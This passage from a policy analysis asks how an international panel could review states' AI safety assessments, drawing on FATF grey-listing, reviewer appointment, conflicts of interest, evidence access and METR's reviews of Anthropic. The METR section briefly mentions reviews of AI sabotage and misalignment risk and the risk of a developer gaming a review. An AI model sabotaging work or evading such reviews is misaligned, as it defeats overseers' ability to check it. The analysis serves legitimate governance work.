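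| Six core Recommendations, on matters such as customer checks and record-keeping | Three or more rated non-compliant or partially compliant |
| 11 outcomes | Nine or more rated low or moderate, at least two of them low |
| 11 outcomes | Six or more rated low |

A government with direct and specific knowledge of a serious problem in another country can also nominate that country. Under an AI agreement, State B could use a similar rule to put a whistleblower's evidence before the panel.

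The FATF gives priority to countries that could do the most damage to the financial system. These are its own members, high-income countries and countries with more than $10 billion in broad money, which is roughly cash plus bank deposits. It can leave out some of the least developed countries if it agrees they pose little risk. A priority country normally has a year to fix its problems before the FATF names it. If it doesn't fix them, the FATF asks for a high-level political commitment to a plan with deadlines, and puts the country on the list.

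The FATF put Monaco on the grey list in June 2024, under the previous round's criteria. By mid-October 2026 it had found Monaco's action plan substantially complete, according to NEWS.MC's *Is Monaco still on the FATF grey list?* (2026). The procedures then require at least five people to visit the country, normally for two days, to confirm that the reforms are in place and that the government intends to keep them. The FATF removed Monaco on October 30 (Brodie, 2026, *Monaco finally exits FATF Grey List in major victory for Principality*), after 28 months on the list.

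Bulgaria, Côte d'Ivoire and the Democratic Republic of the Congo left the FATF's "grey list" on the same day, while Vietnam stayed on it with a warning about slow reform (Ghosh and Strohecker, 2026, *FATF removes Bulgaria, Congo, Ivory Coast and Monaco from 'grey list'*). If a listed country stalls on reform, the FATF can ask its members to have their banks make extra checks, and can later call for stronger countermeasures. Only Iran, North Korea and Myanmar are on its "black list" of high-risk countries.

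### What listing costs

Banks react to a grey-listing because their own regulators expect them to, even though the FATF doesn't forbid business with listed countries. After the October changes, the US Treasury's financial crime office told American institutions to consider the FATF's position when reviewing their policies, according to Newsroom America's *FATF Removes Four Countries From Increased Monitoring List* (2026). Many banks also build country-risk categories into automated systems and update the categories when a new list comes out. Some decide that serving customers in a listed country is no longer worth the effort.

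*The Impact of Gray-Listing on Capital Flows* (Kida and Paetzold, 2021), a working paper from the International Monetary Fund, estimates that capital inflows were lower by 7.6% of GDP around the time a country was listed, with a 95% confidence interval of about 4.6% to 10.5%. It uses quarterly data from 2000 to 2017 for 81 mostly emerging and developing countries, 28 of which had been on the list. Other things also affect capital flows, such as American interest rates and a country's credit rating, so the estimate holds constant a set of control variables chosen from 2,842 candidates. A statistical method called double-selection lasso kept the ones that best predicted either a country's inflows or its listing.

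This figure is a percentage of quarterly GDP. A country that produces $100 billion a year produces about $25 billion a quarter, so the estimated loss would be $1.9 billion a quarter, not $7.6 billion. The estimate depends on how many quarters count as "around the time of listing". Kida and Paetzold used three before the announcement and three after. With one before and one after, the estimate falls to 4.8%.

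A later study, *Do Warnings Change Behavior?* (Lagarda and Verastegui, 2026), found a much smaller effect. It used data on 86 countries, 45 of which had been on the list, and estimated that inflows fell by 1.3% to 2.6% of quarterly GDP, or $325 million to $650 million a quarter for the same imaginary country. It also compared flows just before and just after the FATF published its decisions, and found a drop of 1.2 to 1.4 percentage points. This comparison comes closer to isolating the effect of listing, because an event such as a banking scandal could both scare off investors and lead to a listing, and control variables may not fully separate the scandal's effect from the listing's.

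Older studies had mixed results. Kida and Paetzold cite one of 38 tax havens that found little systematic effect, and one of international payments that found listed countries received 7% to 10% fewer payments. Listing probably reduces inflows, but the 7.6% estimate looks high.

The damage also outlasts the listing. Lagarda and Verastegui found that only 40% to 70% of the lost inflows came back after a country left the list, probably because banks are slow to rebuild relationships they have cut. A panel whose listings carried a similar penalty would therefore need to be fairly sure of a finding before listing a country, since withdrawing a mistaken one would not undo all the harm.

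### Does listing reduce crime?

A fall in investment shows that the penalty hurts the country, but not that the country has become better at stopping criminals. Lagarda and Verastegui say that their results are not evidence of less money laundering.

Governments usually carry out enough reforms to get off the FATF's lists. Kida and Paetzold count 78 countries that were on the grey list at some point between 2000 and 2017. In February 2021 only 21 countries were on either list, so at least 57 of the 78 had got off. The FATF writes the action plans and decides when a country has completed them, so these removals are evidence that governments respond to the FATF, but not that less dirty money passes through their banks. Lagarda and Verastegui cite research by Azinge-Egbiri and colleagues (2025), who argue that listing can trap developing countries in cycles of superficial compliance with real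 economic costs.

Some governments have also complied in ways that harm charities. The FATF wants countries to stop terrorists from raising money through non-profit organisations, which gives governments a respectable excuse to harass organisations they dislike. The Global NPO Coalition on FATF's *Key Outcomes from the June 2025 FATF Plenary Impacting Civil Society* (2025) reports that much of the documented suppression happens during follow-up and grey-listing, when governments most need to show progress. The FATF has changed its procedures so that it can deal with countries that disrupt charities, as the U.S. Treasury puts it, "under the guise of" fighting financial crime. In June 2026 it also changed its standard on terrorist sanctions to protect humanitarian aid.

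Similarly, a government that wanted a better AI rating quickly could order companies to refuse all questions about viruses, or cut off university biologists. Either step would look like action and inconvenience many honest people without improving the government's tests.

The FATF also mainly lists countries with little power. Its *Jurisdictions under Increased Monitoring* (2026) listed 22 jurisdictions in June, including Haiti, Nepal, South Sudan and Yemen, but no G7 country. That alone doesn't prove bias, because poor governments often have weaker controls. The FATF has also listed its own members, including Türkiye from 2021 to 2024, and it evaluates the United States like any other member. According to the U.S. Treasury's *FATF Completes Fourth Round of Mutual Evaluations* (2024), assessors were expected to visit the United States in early 2026.

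Still, a public listing needs consensus in the plenary, where a powerful state has more allies than Haiti does. The closest thing to a test is Russia, whose membership the FATF suspended in 2023 over the war in Ukraine. In June 2026 Russia was still suspended but was on neither list.

### Certifying countries for AI

Trager, Harack and colleagues (2023) propose a version of this model in *International Governance of Civilian AI*. A new International AI Organization would certify countries, not companies or individual AI projects. To be certified, a country would have to show that its oversight of AI met international standards. Other countries would ban imports from uncertified countries if the goods had AI anywhere in their supply chain. They could also refuse to export AI inputs, such as specialised chips, to those countries. Adopting both bans could be a condition of certification, so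 every country that joined would add to the pressure on those outside. The proposal draws on the FATF and the international bodies for aviation and shipping. It does not cover military AI.

Certification suits a review panel in some ways. State A's government would deal with the country's companies, and foreign reviewers would judge the government's system without needing every company's secrets. The trade bans would also give State A a reason to care about the result, which nuclear missions and climate reviews mostly don't do.

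Grey-listing would be hard to replicate for AI because the leading developers are concentrated in the United States and China. It works because the listed country usually needs foreign banks more than they need it. Lagarda and Verastegui found that the fall in inflows was concentrated in emerging and developing economies. Nepal would lose chips and customers if it were uncertified, but the United States would still have many of the best models, and countries that banned its products would bear much of the harm themselves. In September 2026, Britain could not keep its testers' access to unreleased American models when the White House objected.

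Large markets have some influence. American developers want to sell in the European Union, and a joint ban by the EU, Japan and India would be expensive for them. But the coalition would have to maintain the ban while its own businesses lost access to the best tools, and "goods with AI in their supply chain" could soon include nearly everything. Few governments seem likely to do this because a review found that an American trial had too few volunteers.

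An AI review modeled on the FATF would work better if the United States and China joined at the start. Each has reasons to stop terrorists from getting help with weapons through a third country, and few third countries could manage if they lost access to both. The FATF began with the G7, the European Commission and eight other countries, and its standards spread from there. Having the United States and China as founding members would help bring other countries up to a standard the two had accepted. It would do much less to make either of them, whose AI models matter most, accept a bad rating.

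Trade bans are also poorly suited to preventing weapons uplift, because customs officers can't stop people from downloading an open-weight model from an uncertified country. A certificate based on a six-year cycle would soon be out of date. State A's evaluator might be competent at testing this year's chatbots but not know how to test the agents that replace them. The panel would therefore need to review individual assessments between full evaluations, and reopen a rating when a new kind of model appeared.

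### State A's two ratings

Suppose State A has passed a strong law that requires tests before release, makes the national evaluator a separate public body and lets a minister block a dangerous model. The table gives the ratings a panel might reach if it used the FATF's terms and had only the 40-page summary as evidence of what happens in practice.

| Question | Technical compliance | Effectiveness |
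|---|---|---|
| Does State A test all its leading models? | Compliant: the law requires it | Moderate at best: the summary covers one model and doesn't list the others |
| Are the tests strong enough? | Partially compliant: the law requires human trials but sets no minimum size | Low: 20 volunteers, and no record of the effort put into elicitation |
| Is the evaluator independent of developers? | Compliant: it is a separate public body | Moderate: some of the evidence is the developer's own report |
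| Does the government act on bad results? | Compliant: the minister can block a release | Low: State A gives no example |

State A does well on paper and badly in practice. If the panel averaged the two columns, State A would look mediocre, and State B might not notice that the tests were the problem. Some of the low ratings may be unfair, perhaps because the minister has never had a reason to block anything. But under the FATF's rule, State A has to prove its case, and it could do much of that by filing the transcripts it left out.

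A low rating for effectiveness would mean that State B had no good reason to believe the finding of "no significant uplift". It would not mean that State A's model helps people make weapons, or that State A has broken the agreement. State A could respond with a larger trial. Hong and colleagues ran and published theirs in about eight months, so State A would probably have enough time if the panel waited a year before naming it publicly, as the FATF normally does. However, the model could be on sale throughout that year.

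## Who would appoint the reviewers?

A low rating for State A would persuade other governments only if they trusted the people who gave it. State A would object to reviewers from a rival government or a competitor of its companies, and State B would object to anyone State A had picked. Existing bodies choose their experts in four ways.

| Body | Who nominates | Who chooses | Term | Main rule on conflicts of interest |
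|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPCW Scientific Advisory Board | Member states | The Director-General, after consulting them | Three years, up to twice in a row | Members disclose anything that could affect their impartiality or the appearance of it |
| Advisory panel of the *International AI Safety Report* | Governments and international organisations | The same governments and organisations | No fixed term | The report should be open about contributors' interests |
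| UN panel on AI | Candidates apply; states can also nominate | The Secretary-General proposes a list and the General Assembly appoints it | Three years | Candidates and members disclose all conflicts |
| UNFCCC review teams | Experts apply, and their own governments approve or reject them | The secretariat | One review | Nobody reviews their own country, or a country that nominated or funds them |

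### Four ways to choose experts

The OPCW gives most of the power over appointments to its Director-General. Under the *Terms of Reference of the Scientific Advisory Board* (2011), the Director-General appoints the board's 25 members from the states' nominees, and must cover the relevant sciences and treat the regions fairly. One person choosing the whole board can notice that it lacks a toxicologist and appoint one, which 25 governments choosing separately might not do.

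The Director-General also handles conflicts of interest. A member who discloses one may have to give up the outside activity or stop working with the board, and members must report colleagues' conflicts as well as their own. This works for an advisory board, but on a panel that judged governments, a state could press the Director-General to find that its harshest critic on the panel had a conflict.

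Governments have the most control over the advisory panel of the *International AI Safety Report*. Under the original procedures, set out in the UK government's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* (2024), every country at the Bletchley summit could name one person, with no outside check. By July 2025, about half of the 31 people on the UK government's *International AI Safety Report* membership list worked for a ministry or public agency. The American nominee was a lawyer at the Department of Commerce, which also houses CAISI. The EU's nominee came from the AI Office, which receives developers' risk reports.

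These choices do little harm on a panel that only comments on drafts, since the report's chair picks the writers. If a review panel were appointed this way, officials could end up judging their own department's tests. Some seats might also stay empty. Australia and the Philippines had not yet named anyone when Britain updated the list.

The UN panel began with an open call, and more than 2,600 people from over 140 countries applied for the 40 unpaid places, according to the United Nations' *FAQ*. The United Nations' *Open Call for Candidates* lists the fields it wanted. UN India's *Indian professor among 40 experts on new UN AI panel* reports that the International Telecommunication Union, UNESCO and the UN's digital office screened the applicants. The Secretary-General then proposed 19 women and 21 men. The UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and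 functioning* (2025) required him to balance regions and sexes, allowed no more than two members of the same nationality or affiliation, and barred UN employees.

The General Assembly appointed the panel's 40 members in February 2026 by 117 votes to two, with the United States voting against. Digital Watch's *UN General Assembly appoints experts to the Independent International Scientific Panel* reports that Ukraine, one of two countries to abstain, was worried about a possible conflict of interest involving an expert nominated by Russia. A vote on a complete list gives a state little chance to object to one name. The important decisions come earlier, when officials cut 2,600 applicants to 40.

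All 40 terms end on February 11, 2029, according to IISD, a research organisation that follows UN negotiations. *A Defining Moment for the United Nations and the Future of AI* (Hickok, Rotenberg and colleagues, 2026) points out that António Guterres, who proposed the first list, is stepping down as Secretary-General. Somebody else would therefore draw up the next one. A review panel would do better to replace a few members at a time, or it could lose everyone who remembered how it had judged State A's last assessment. The OPCW board's membership changes gradually. Four members joined in January 2025 and seven were due to leave at the end of that year, according to the OPCW's *Report of the Scientific Advisory Board at its Thirty-Ninth Session* (2025).

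Climate reviewers are drawn from a roster rather than a standing panel. Experts apply to join, and each expert's own government approves or rejects the application (UNFCCC's *Roster of Experts*). For each review, the secretariat picks a team from roster members who have completed its training. The rules for developed countries' reports, in the UNFCCC's *Report of the Conference of the Parties on its twentieth session* (2015), exclude the reviewed country's nationals and anybody it nominated or funds. Each team has one leader from a developed country and one from a developing country, and if possible somebody who speaks the reviewed country's language. The same team can't review a country twice in a row. The Paris Agreement's rules, which Gender Climate Tracker's *Modalities, procedures and guidelines for the transparency framework for action and support* reproduces, keep the requirements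 on leaders, language and consecutive reviews.

The roster suits an AI review panel best, because State A would have no say in who reviewed it. But each government can keep its own critics off the roster. If most of the specialists live in two or three countries, those countries could leave the panel short of reviewers by approving nobody. The climate rules also let intergovernmental organisations nominate experts, and an AI agreement could use the same rule to get around a government that blocks its own scientists.

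### How much say should governments have?

States argued about who should appoint the experts when they negotiated the UN's AI panel. Oweke, who represented a bloc of 134 developing countries in UN negotiations on AI, describes the dispute in *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*. The bloc wanted governments to have a larger role in nominating experts and a limited way to guide the panel on administration and governance. Richer countries "fervently opposed" any channel through which governments might influence the panel.

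The resolution gives the developing countries very little. The Secretary-General must give "due consideration" to states' nominations but need not accept any. The states also couldn't agree on detailed principles for running the panel. Its chairs have to write their own rules, including those on conflicts of interest, whereas in the IPCC and its counterpart for biodiversity, a meeting of all member states decides them.

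Both sides had reasonable concerns about who should appoint the reviewers. A government that picks its own expert can pick a loyal one, and the expert may expect to need that government's support later. But governments also find it easy to ignore scientists they had no part in choosing, and a country without a leading AI company has few ways to influence the subject besides appointing a reviewer. Oweke argues that a panel can fail through too much government involvement or too little.

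The richer countries' objection is stronger for a panel that judges states, because a loyal nominee could protect an ally or attack a rival. The developing countries' claim is also stronger, because most of them can't test the leading models and so would depend most on the panel's verdicts.

One compromise would be to divide the work between states and experts. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI Input* (2025), a submission to the UN negotiators, suggested a council of 40 states alongside a committee of 15 to 20 technical experts. In a review system, such a council could set the budget and the conflict-of-interest rules, and the experts could choose the review teams and write the findings. A state on the council could then vote on the rules for all reviews, but not on its own review.

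Geographic balance doesn't guarantee independence from powerful countries. The United Nations' *Panel Members* lists only two people under the United States, the maximum for any country, but at least six members have their main job at an American university, including those listed under Iran, Senegal and Latvia. These members may know more about conditions in their home countries than their American colleagues do, but their employers are American, and their research grants may be too. If State A were the United States, a rule that excluded only American citizens would leave most of them eligible. A review panel would need to ask about candidates' employers and research funding as well as their citizenship.

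### Independence from the companies

Four of the UN panel's 40 members work mainly for large American technology companies, one each at Microsoft, Google DeepMind, Meta and Salesforce. Another is a managing director at Sberbank, a Russian bank. The founder of the Chinese company Alibaba Cloud is also a member, though he now directs a research laboratory. Nearly all governments wanted the panel to keep big companies from influencing its experts, but Oweke doubts that it can.

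In July, Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026) raised a broader complaint in *UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence*. The panel had named its funders (the governments of Germany, Japan and Spain, and the Omidyar Network Fund, a private foundation), but it hadn't disclosed how much each gave or on what conditions. It also hadn't published declarations of its members' interests. Tucker and colleagues argue that outsiders therefore have to take the panel's independence on trust, though they stress that the missing disclosures are not evidence that anyone has captured it. Dignum had served on the UN advisory body that recommended creating the panel, so the criticism doesn't come from people who opposed the idea.

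The UN's general answer, in its FAQ, is that members serve as individuals and must disclose every financial, professional or personal interest that could create a conflict. This addresses only part of the complaint, because disclosure to the UN doesn't give State B access to the form, and the UN doesn't explain in the FAQ who decides when a member should step aside.

In September, Ahmed (2026) reported in *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel's Ties* that the panel had close ties to donors who had financed companies it had assessed. The panel had just published its brief on OpenAI's agents, and one of its members works for Microsoft, a major investor in OpenAI. An acknowledged conflict doesn't show that anyone changed a finding, but unless the panel publishes recusals, readers can't tell whether that member helped write the brief.

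The drafts of the UN resolution show that states took conflicts of interest seriously. The June draft (United Nations, 2025) only encouraged candidates to disclose "actual, potential and perceived" conflicts. The July draft (United Nations, 2025) made disclosure compulsory but no longer mentioned perceived conflicts. The OPCW's rule is broader than the July draft because it covers the appearance of impartiality, which matters a great deal for a review panel. The InterAcademy Partnership's *IAP Policy on Conflicts of Interest*, which a global network of science academies wrote for its study panels, warns that allegations of bias can undermine a report however competent its writers are.

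Other bodies go further than the UN panel. According to Tucker and colleagues, the European Medicines Agency publishes each expert's declaration in a searchable database, and the World Health Organization discloses interests before meetings and reports. The IPCC keeps its forms confidential, but a standing committee reviews them. Tucker and colleagues recommend public declarations, a committee, and rules on when a member must withdraw. A review panel would benefit from public declarations because State B could check them itself, and from a committee because it would be harder to pressure than a single Director-General.

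There is a good case for including people from industry anyway. Company staff have had the most practice at getting the best out of a model, and a reviewer needs that skill to notice that State A's testers gave up too early. The OPCW deliberately recruits from chemical companies and from defence and military organisations. Britain's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory announced that one of its scientists had joined the OPCW board in 2020. He had been the senior scientific adviser on the clean-up after the 2018 nerve-agent attack in Salisbury. A board without people like him would know much less about chemical weapons. Excluding company staff also wouldn't remove the companies' influence, because the companies fund much academic research on AI.

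However, an OPCW adviser's opinion seldom decides whether the adviser's employer can sell a product, while the AI reviewers' opinions might do so regularly. An employee of State A's developer would have a reason to approve weak tests, and an employee of a competitor would have a reason to reject good ones. The European Commission (2025) expects members of its own scientific panel, which helps enforce the AI Act, to be independent of every AI provider. The Irish Council for Civil Liberties' *Submission to the European Commission on the establishment of the Scientific Panel* (2024) had urged the Commission to avoid even the appearance of a conflict of interest.

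The stricter European rule fits a review panel better than the UN rule does. The panel could still ask company specialists to explain their methods and comment on State A's, as long as those specialists didn't vote or write the findings. It could also appoint former employees who had sold their shares and had left the company a couple of years earlier.

### Too few people know enough

A reviewer of State A's summary needs to know weapons science to judge the substitute tasks, AI evaluation to judge the elicitation, and trial statistics to judge the size of the trial. Few people are likely to be expert in all three, so a team has to combine specialists who can at least follow each other's arguments.

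The membership of existing bodies suggests that these fields are far apart. None of the UN panel's 40 biographies mentions chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, which is unsurprising given its civilian remit. In April 2025, the OPCW's working group on chemical forensics reported that chemical analysts lacked experience with AI tools, and that some of the laboratories the OPCW relies on couldn't use online AI tools on their secure computer systems. The people who know most about chemical weapons may therefore have had the least practice with the leading models. The board asked the OPCW to hire more staff who understood emerging technologies.

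Climate review once seemed to face a similar shortage. Before the Paris Agreement's reviews began, the GHG Management Institute estimated that they would need about three times as many experts as were available. The UNFCCC has since certified 1,700 people. Having a settled method to teach made this easier. AI evaluators have no such method yet, and governments restrict who can learn the details of weapons-making.

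If ten governments each filed five assessments a year and each review team had seven members, the panel would need to fill 350 places a year, which would take 175 people serving twice. It would compete for these people with AI companies, which pay well, and with the national evaluators.

Security clearance requirements further reduce the supply of reviewers. Governments normally clear their own citizens, and State A has little reason to accept another country's clearance for its own weapons secrets. OPCW board members instead sign individual secrecy agreements with the Director-General. A similar agreement might satisfy State A for company secrets, but probably not for classified test questions.

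Suppose 60 people in the world could fill one of the AI evaluation seats on a team. Excluding the 25 who are State A's citizens leaves 35, and excluding another 15 who work for AI companies leaves 20. If State A refuses to clear half of those, only ten can review its assessments. With three such seats on each team and five assessments a year from State A alone, those ten people would have to fill 15 places.

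Some of the ten might also have to withdraw from particular cases. Many would work for national evaluators, and they would have a reason to be lenient because their own assessments would also come up for review, perhaps by someone from State A. Some evaluators also depend on State A's companies. If State A were the United States, a reviewer from Britain's AISI would be judging a government that had cut off AISI's access to new models weeks earlier.

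### A seven-person team for State A

Suppose the panel's secretariat has to choose a team under four rules, mostly adapted from existing bodies:

- **Nationality:** nobody from State A, and no more than two people from any other country.
- **Region:** at least one person from each of the UN's five regional groups.
- **Employer:** nobody who works for an AI developer.
- **Expertise:** two weapons scientists, three AI evaluators and two trial statisticians.

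The secretariat easily fills the first six places with a British virologist from a defence laboratory, a Dutch chemist, an evaluator from AISI, an evaluator from Singapore, and statisticians from Kenya and Brazil. These six cover four of the regional groups but not Eastern Europe, so the seventh person has to be an Eastern European AI evaluator who isn't a citizen of State A and doesn't work for a developer. Nobody on the roster meets all of these conditions, though four people come close.

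| Candidate for the last place | Rule the choice would break | Likely objection |
|---|---|---|
| Polish evaluator at a university who has also become a citizen of State A | Nationality | State B suspects loyalty to State A |
| Canadian evaluator at a university | Region | Four of the seven would come from the Western group |
| Romanian evaluator employed by State A's leading developer | Employer | The reviewer's salary depends on the model |
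| Czech trial statistician at a university | Expertise | Only two people could judge the elicitation |

The secretariat should probably choose the Canadian. State A's summary omits how hard its testers tried, so the team needs all three evaluators, and the other two qualified candidates have close ties to State A. The secretariat could make up for the missing region by putting more Eastern Europeans on other teams. UNFCCC's rules for developed countries' reports already set a goal of balancing richer and poorer countries across all the teams, rather than a quota for each.

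That solution is easier to defend if State A is China than if it is the United States. In the American case, four of the seven reviewers would come from US allies, and China would have good reason to complain. The secretariat could replace the British virologist with a South African one, leaving three Western members and breaking no further rule. But the panel would then lose a scientist whose government might already have an arrangement for sharing secrets with State A.

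State A could still unbalance the team by refusing to clear a reviewer. If it refused the evaluator from Singapore, the team would lose its only member from Asia and a third of its experience in testing AI. The agreement could limit each state to one or two refusals per review and require a written reason for each. If State A reached its limit and still wouldn't show its evidence to the replacements, the panel could treat that evidence as missing.

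## What evidence may the reviewers see?

State A might accept all seven reviewers and still refuse to show them its test questions. The agreement would have to specify in advance what the reviewers could read, or every review would begin with a dispute over access.

### Five levels of access

The table lists five levels of access, from least to most. Each level normally includes the ones above it, although a state could offer interviews while withholding its transcripts.

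| Level | What the reviewer gets | What the reviewer gains | What the state or company risks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public summary | Conclusions and headline scores that anyone can read | A clear statement of the claim, which the panel can quote freely | Little, apart from embarrassment if the claim is wrong |
| Full report with redactions | Methods and results, with sensitive passages blacked out | The structure of the argument and the location of the gaps | Readers may guess a hidden passage from the text around it |
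| Unredacted report | The complete report | A chance to see whether the hidden passages support the conclusion | One leaked file could expose dangerous findings or a company's methods |
| Raw transcripts and participant data | Prompts, the model's answers and each volunteer's results | The ability to recount and reanalyse the results | Leaks of usable weapons information, tricks that defeat safeguards, and volunteers' personal data |
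| Interviews or a visit to a secure reading room | Conversations with the testers, and supervised reading of material that can't leave the building | Explanations of things nobody wrote down | Staff may say too much, and visitors remember what they read |

In a document-only review, the most that reviewers can see is the unredacted report. State A's 40-page summary gives them less than a redacted report would, because it leaves out the prompts and how much effort the testers made, and doesn't mark the gaps. Reviewers with more access generally find more faults in the testing, though some faults are visible even in a summary.

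Different readers can have different levels of access. The panel could read the raw transcripts, while State B read a redacted report and the public read a summary. State B would then depend on the panel to assess the redacted material.

Reviewers using a secure reading room leave their phones outside and take no copies. The host may also want to inspect their notes before they leave, which keeps secrets in the building but could let the host remove an awkward observation. The agreement could allow the host to object to a note only if it contained a secret, and have the panel's secretariat settle disputes.

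### Three reasons for withholding evidence

Some evidence would help someone make a weapon. A transcript in which a model correctly explains how to produce a nerve agent is dangerous whoever leaks it, and it will still be dangerous in 20 years. Secrecy agreements are a weak remedy because nobody can undo a leak. It is safer to let very few reviewers read such evidence and give the others a description. The statisticians on State A's review team, for example, need only the number of answers that the weapons scientists judged correct. The law may also limit sharing. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 forbids nuclear-armed states to help others make nuclear weapons, so a government might refuse to show bomb-related questions to a reviewer from a country without nuclear weapons.

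National secrets are a problem only if certain people see them. State A's questions may reveal which production methods its defence scientists take seriously, or what its intelligence services know about a terrorist group. State A might show them to a scientist from an allied country but not to one from State B. The remedy is to choose the readers by clearance and nationality, or to separate the secret from the evidence, since the panel usually needs to know that a question is realistic but not how State A found out.

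Trade secrets include training methods, computing budgets and the abilities of unreleased models. They mostly matter to competitors, and many lose their value within a year or two because the industry moves fast. A company could therefore let the panel publish a passage about them after 18 months, but the same delay would not make details of a nerve agent safe to publish. Contracts and fines also work better for trade secrets than for weapons information, since money can compensate a company for a leak.

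A transcript of an unreleased model answering a classified question about a pathogen would raise all three problems. State A should have to label each redaction with its reason. If it could mark every redaction "confidential", it could hide evidence of a badly run trial among redactions that protect real weapons secrets.

### How treaties handle secrets

The Chemical Weapons Convention has a Confidentiality Annex, partly because its inspectors visit commercial chemical plants. The annex requires the OPCW to request only the minimum information it needs. Staff see confidential data only if their work requires it, and their secrecy agreements last for five years after they leave. A state gets at least 30 days' notice before a staff member is cleared to see confidential information about activities on its territory. The Director-General must investigate suspected leaks, and in serious cases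 can waive a staff member's immunity from prosecution. A special commission settles disputes between a state and the OPCW. The OPCW isn't liable for leaks by its staff, so a company that lost a trade secret this way could not recover its losses from the organisation.

During some inspections, the convention also lets the host cover equipment, log off computers or limit who enters a room. The host must then make every reasonable effort to answer the inspectors' concerns in another way. An AI agreement could use the same rule. State A could refuse to show the panel a transcript, but it would have to offer other evidence that answered the panel's question.

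The IAEA releases the reports of its plant safety teams after 90 days unless the host country objects, but keeps the reports of its nuclear security missions confidential unless the host publishes them. Keeping a security report confidential does little harm to the mission's purpose, because the advice is for the host. An AI review panel's findings would be for the other signatories, who would need at least the verdict and the main reasons for it.

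Climate reviewers have an easier problem. If a country has only one factory making a certain chemical, its emissions figure could reveal the factory's output to competitors. The country can enter "C", for confidential, and merge the figure into a larger category, so that the national total still includes it. Reviewers can ask for the original figure but must keep it confidential. State A could likewise merge its scores on several dangerous topics into one. But a reviewer of State A's tests would also need to know whether the questions were any good, and couldn't judge that from a combined score.

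### Selective disclosure

The Canadian AI Safety Institute's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, published on July 8, 2026, recommends "selective disclosure", in which evaluators are as open as they can be by default but hold back details that would enable misuse, compromise safety or spoil the test.

The amount of evidence shared depends on the audience. The public should get enough to understand the results, but not enough to help with misuse. Trusted actors, such as governments, evaluation networks and independent oversight bodies, can receive more sensitive material under suitable controls. Developers may need the full details of a weakness to fix it.

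For chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear tests, the Canadian AI Safety Institute suggests describing dangerous questions instead of releasing them. The evaluator would explain how it wrote and validated the questions, and could add invented examples. For example, State A could report that it used 200 questions, and that two weapons scientists wrote each one and a third checked it. It could attach five harmless questions of similar difficulty. A reviewer would learn a good deal about the test without reading the dangerous questions.

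The institute also wants every evaluator to report the test's purpose and method, the model's version and settings, the uncertainty and any conflicts of interest. In its example, a model that answers 83 of 100 questions correctly has a 95% confidence interval of 74% to 89%, so another model that scores 87 may not be better. In most cases, none of the information the institute wants reported is secret. State A would find it difficult to justify, under these guidelines, not saying how hard its testers had tried.

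Evaluators also keep harmless questions private so that later models don't train on them. The institute thinks evaluators would have to withhold a large part of each test to reduce this risk substantially. A state could object for the same reason to giving the questions to a panel with members from rival countries, whose developers would benefit from seeing them.

The Canadian advice works best among governments that already trust each other. The institute belongs to an international network of evaluators whose other members include France, Singapore and the European Union. *Which Information should the UK and US AISI share* (Thurnherr, 2025) similarly proposes that the British and American institutes share some categories of information with the international network, withhold others, and decide on the rest case by case. Both proposals let whoever holds the secret decide whether to share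 it. That is reasonable for voluntary cooperation, but under a binding agreement it would let State A decide which evidence could count against it.

### METR's reviews of Anthropic

The best recent example of outside review with internal access involves a company rather than a government. METR, the non-profit evaluator that investigated the Hugging Face incident, has reviewed several of Anthropic's risk reports. METR lists reviews on sabotage by AI models, misalignment and the automation of research, but none on chemical or biological weapons. Yet according to the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), the company's report disclosed a gap in its classifiers that had gone unnoticed for eleven months and affected its assessment of known chemical and biological weapons.

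METR's access has grown over time. For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic supplied both redacted and unredacted drafts, so the reviewers could see what would be withheld from the public. METR said then that its practices would not withstand a developer that tried to game the review. In the next sabotage review, in March 2026, METR (2026) saw five passages that Anthropic had cut from the public version and received answers to more than two dozen questions.

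In May, METR (2026) found that another Anthropic report did not adequately support its conclusion that the company's models posed a very low risk of catastrophe through automated research. Part of the evidence was a survey of how Anthropic's staff used the models. METR objected to the survey's size and framing, and found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a negative one. METR still agreed that the risk was very low, based on other evidence that included its own tests. An updated review by METR (2026) adds that Anthropic's report relied substantially on non-public evidence, some of which it only summarised, and that METR had not judged whether leaving this evidence out was appropriate. A panel could easily find, similarly, that State A's conclusion is probably right but that its assessment doesn't establish it.

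On November 5, METR published its most ambitious review of Anthropic, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which assessed how much faster the company was improving its models and whether AI was responsible. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes how the review was done. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff worked on it for eleven weeks, from August 12 to October 29. They held about 15 interviews and examined internal data on benchmark scores, computing power, headcount and the use of AI. METR took no payment but had free use of Anthropic's models, mostly for analysing data.

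This was close to the highest of the five levels, but *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic could decline individual requests and that METR neither requested nor received access to try the unreleased models. But for an earlier exercise, METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI had each provided access to their most capable internal models.

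Most of the METR team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. They would not have been surprised if the true figure were near 1.3 or 3 times as fast. The main statistical evidence was an index combining many benchmarks. Scores on Anthropic's version of the index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable choices in the analysis gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models gave 1.4. METR also guessed that AI accounted for roughly 80% of the current acceleration.

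With a range that wide, the unpublished evidence matters a lot. Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, and METR reports that the company removed a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to keep out confidential information that "could accelerate other AI developers". METR listed the kinds of evidence it had seen but could not discuss, including estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Some redactions were hard even to describe without revealing their contents.

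In public comments cited by Brinsa, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but said the details were commercially sensitive and could show other laboratories how to go faster. The defence is plausible, since a list of what speeds up AI research would be valuable to a competitor. But Anthropic alone decided what to remove, and outsiders can't tell whether it removed more than it needed to. METR wrote that readers had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

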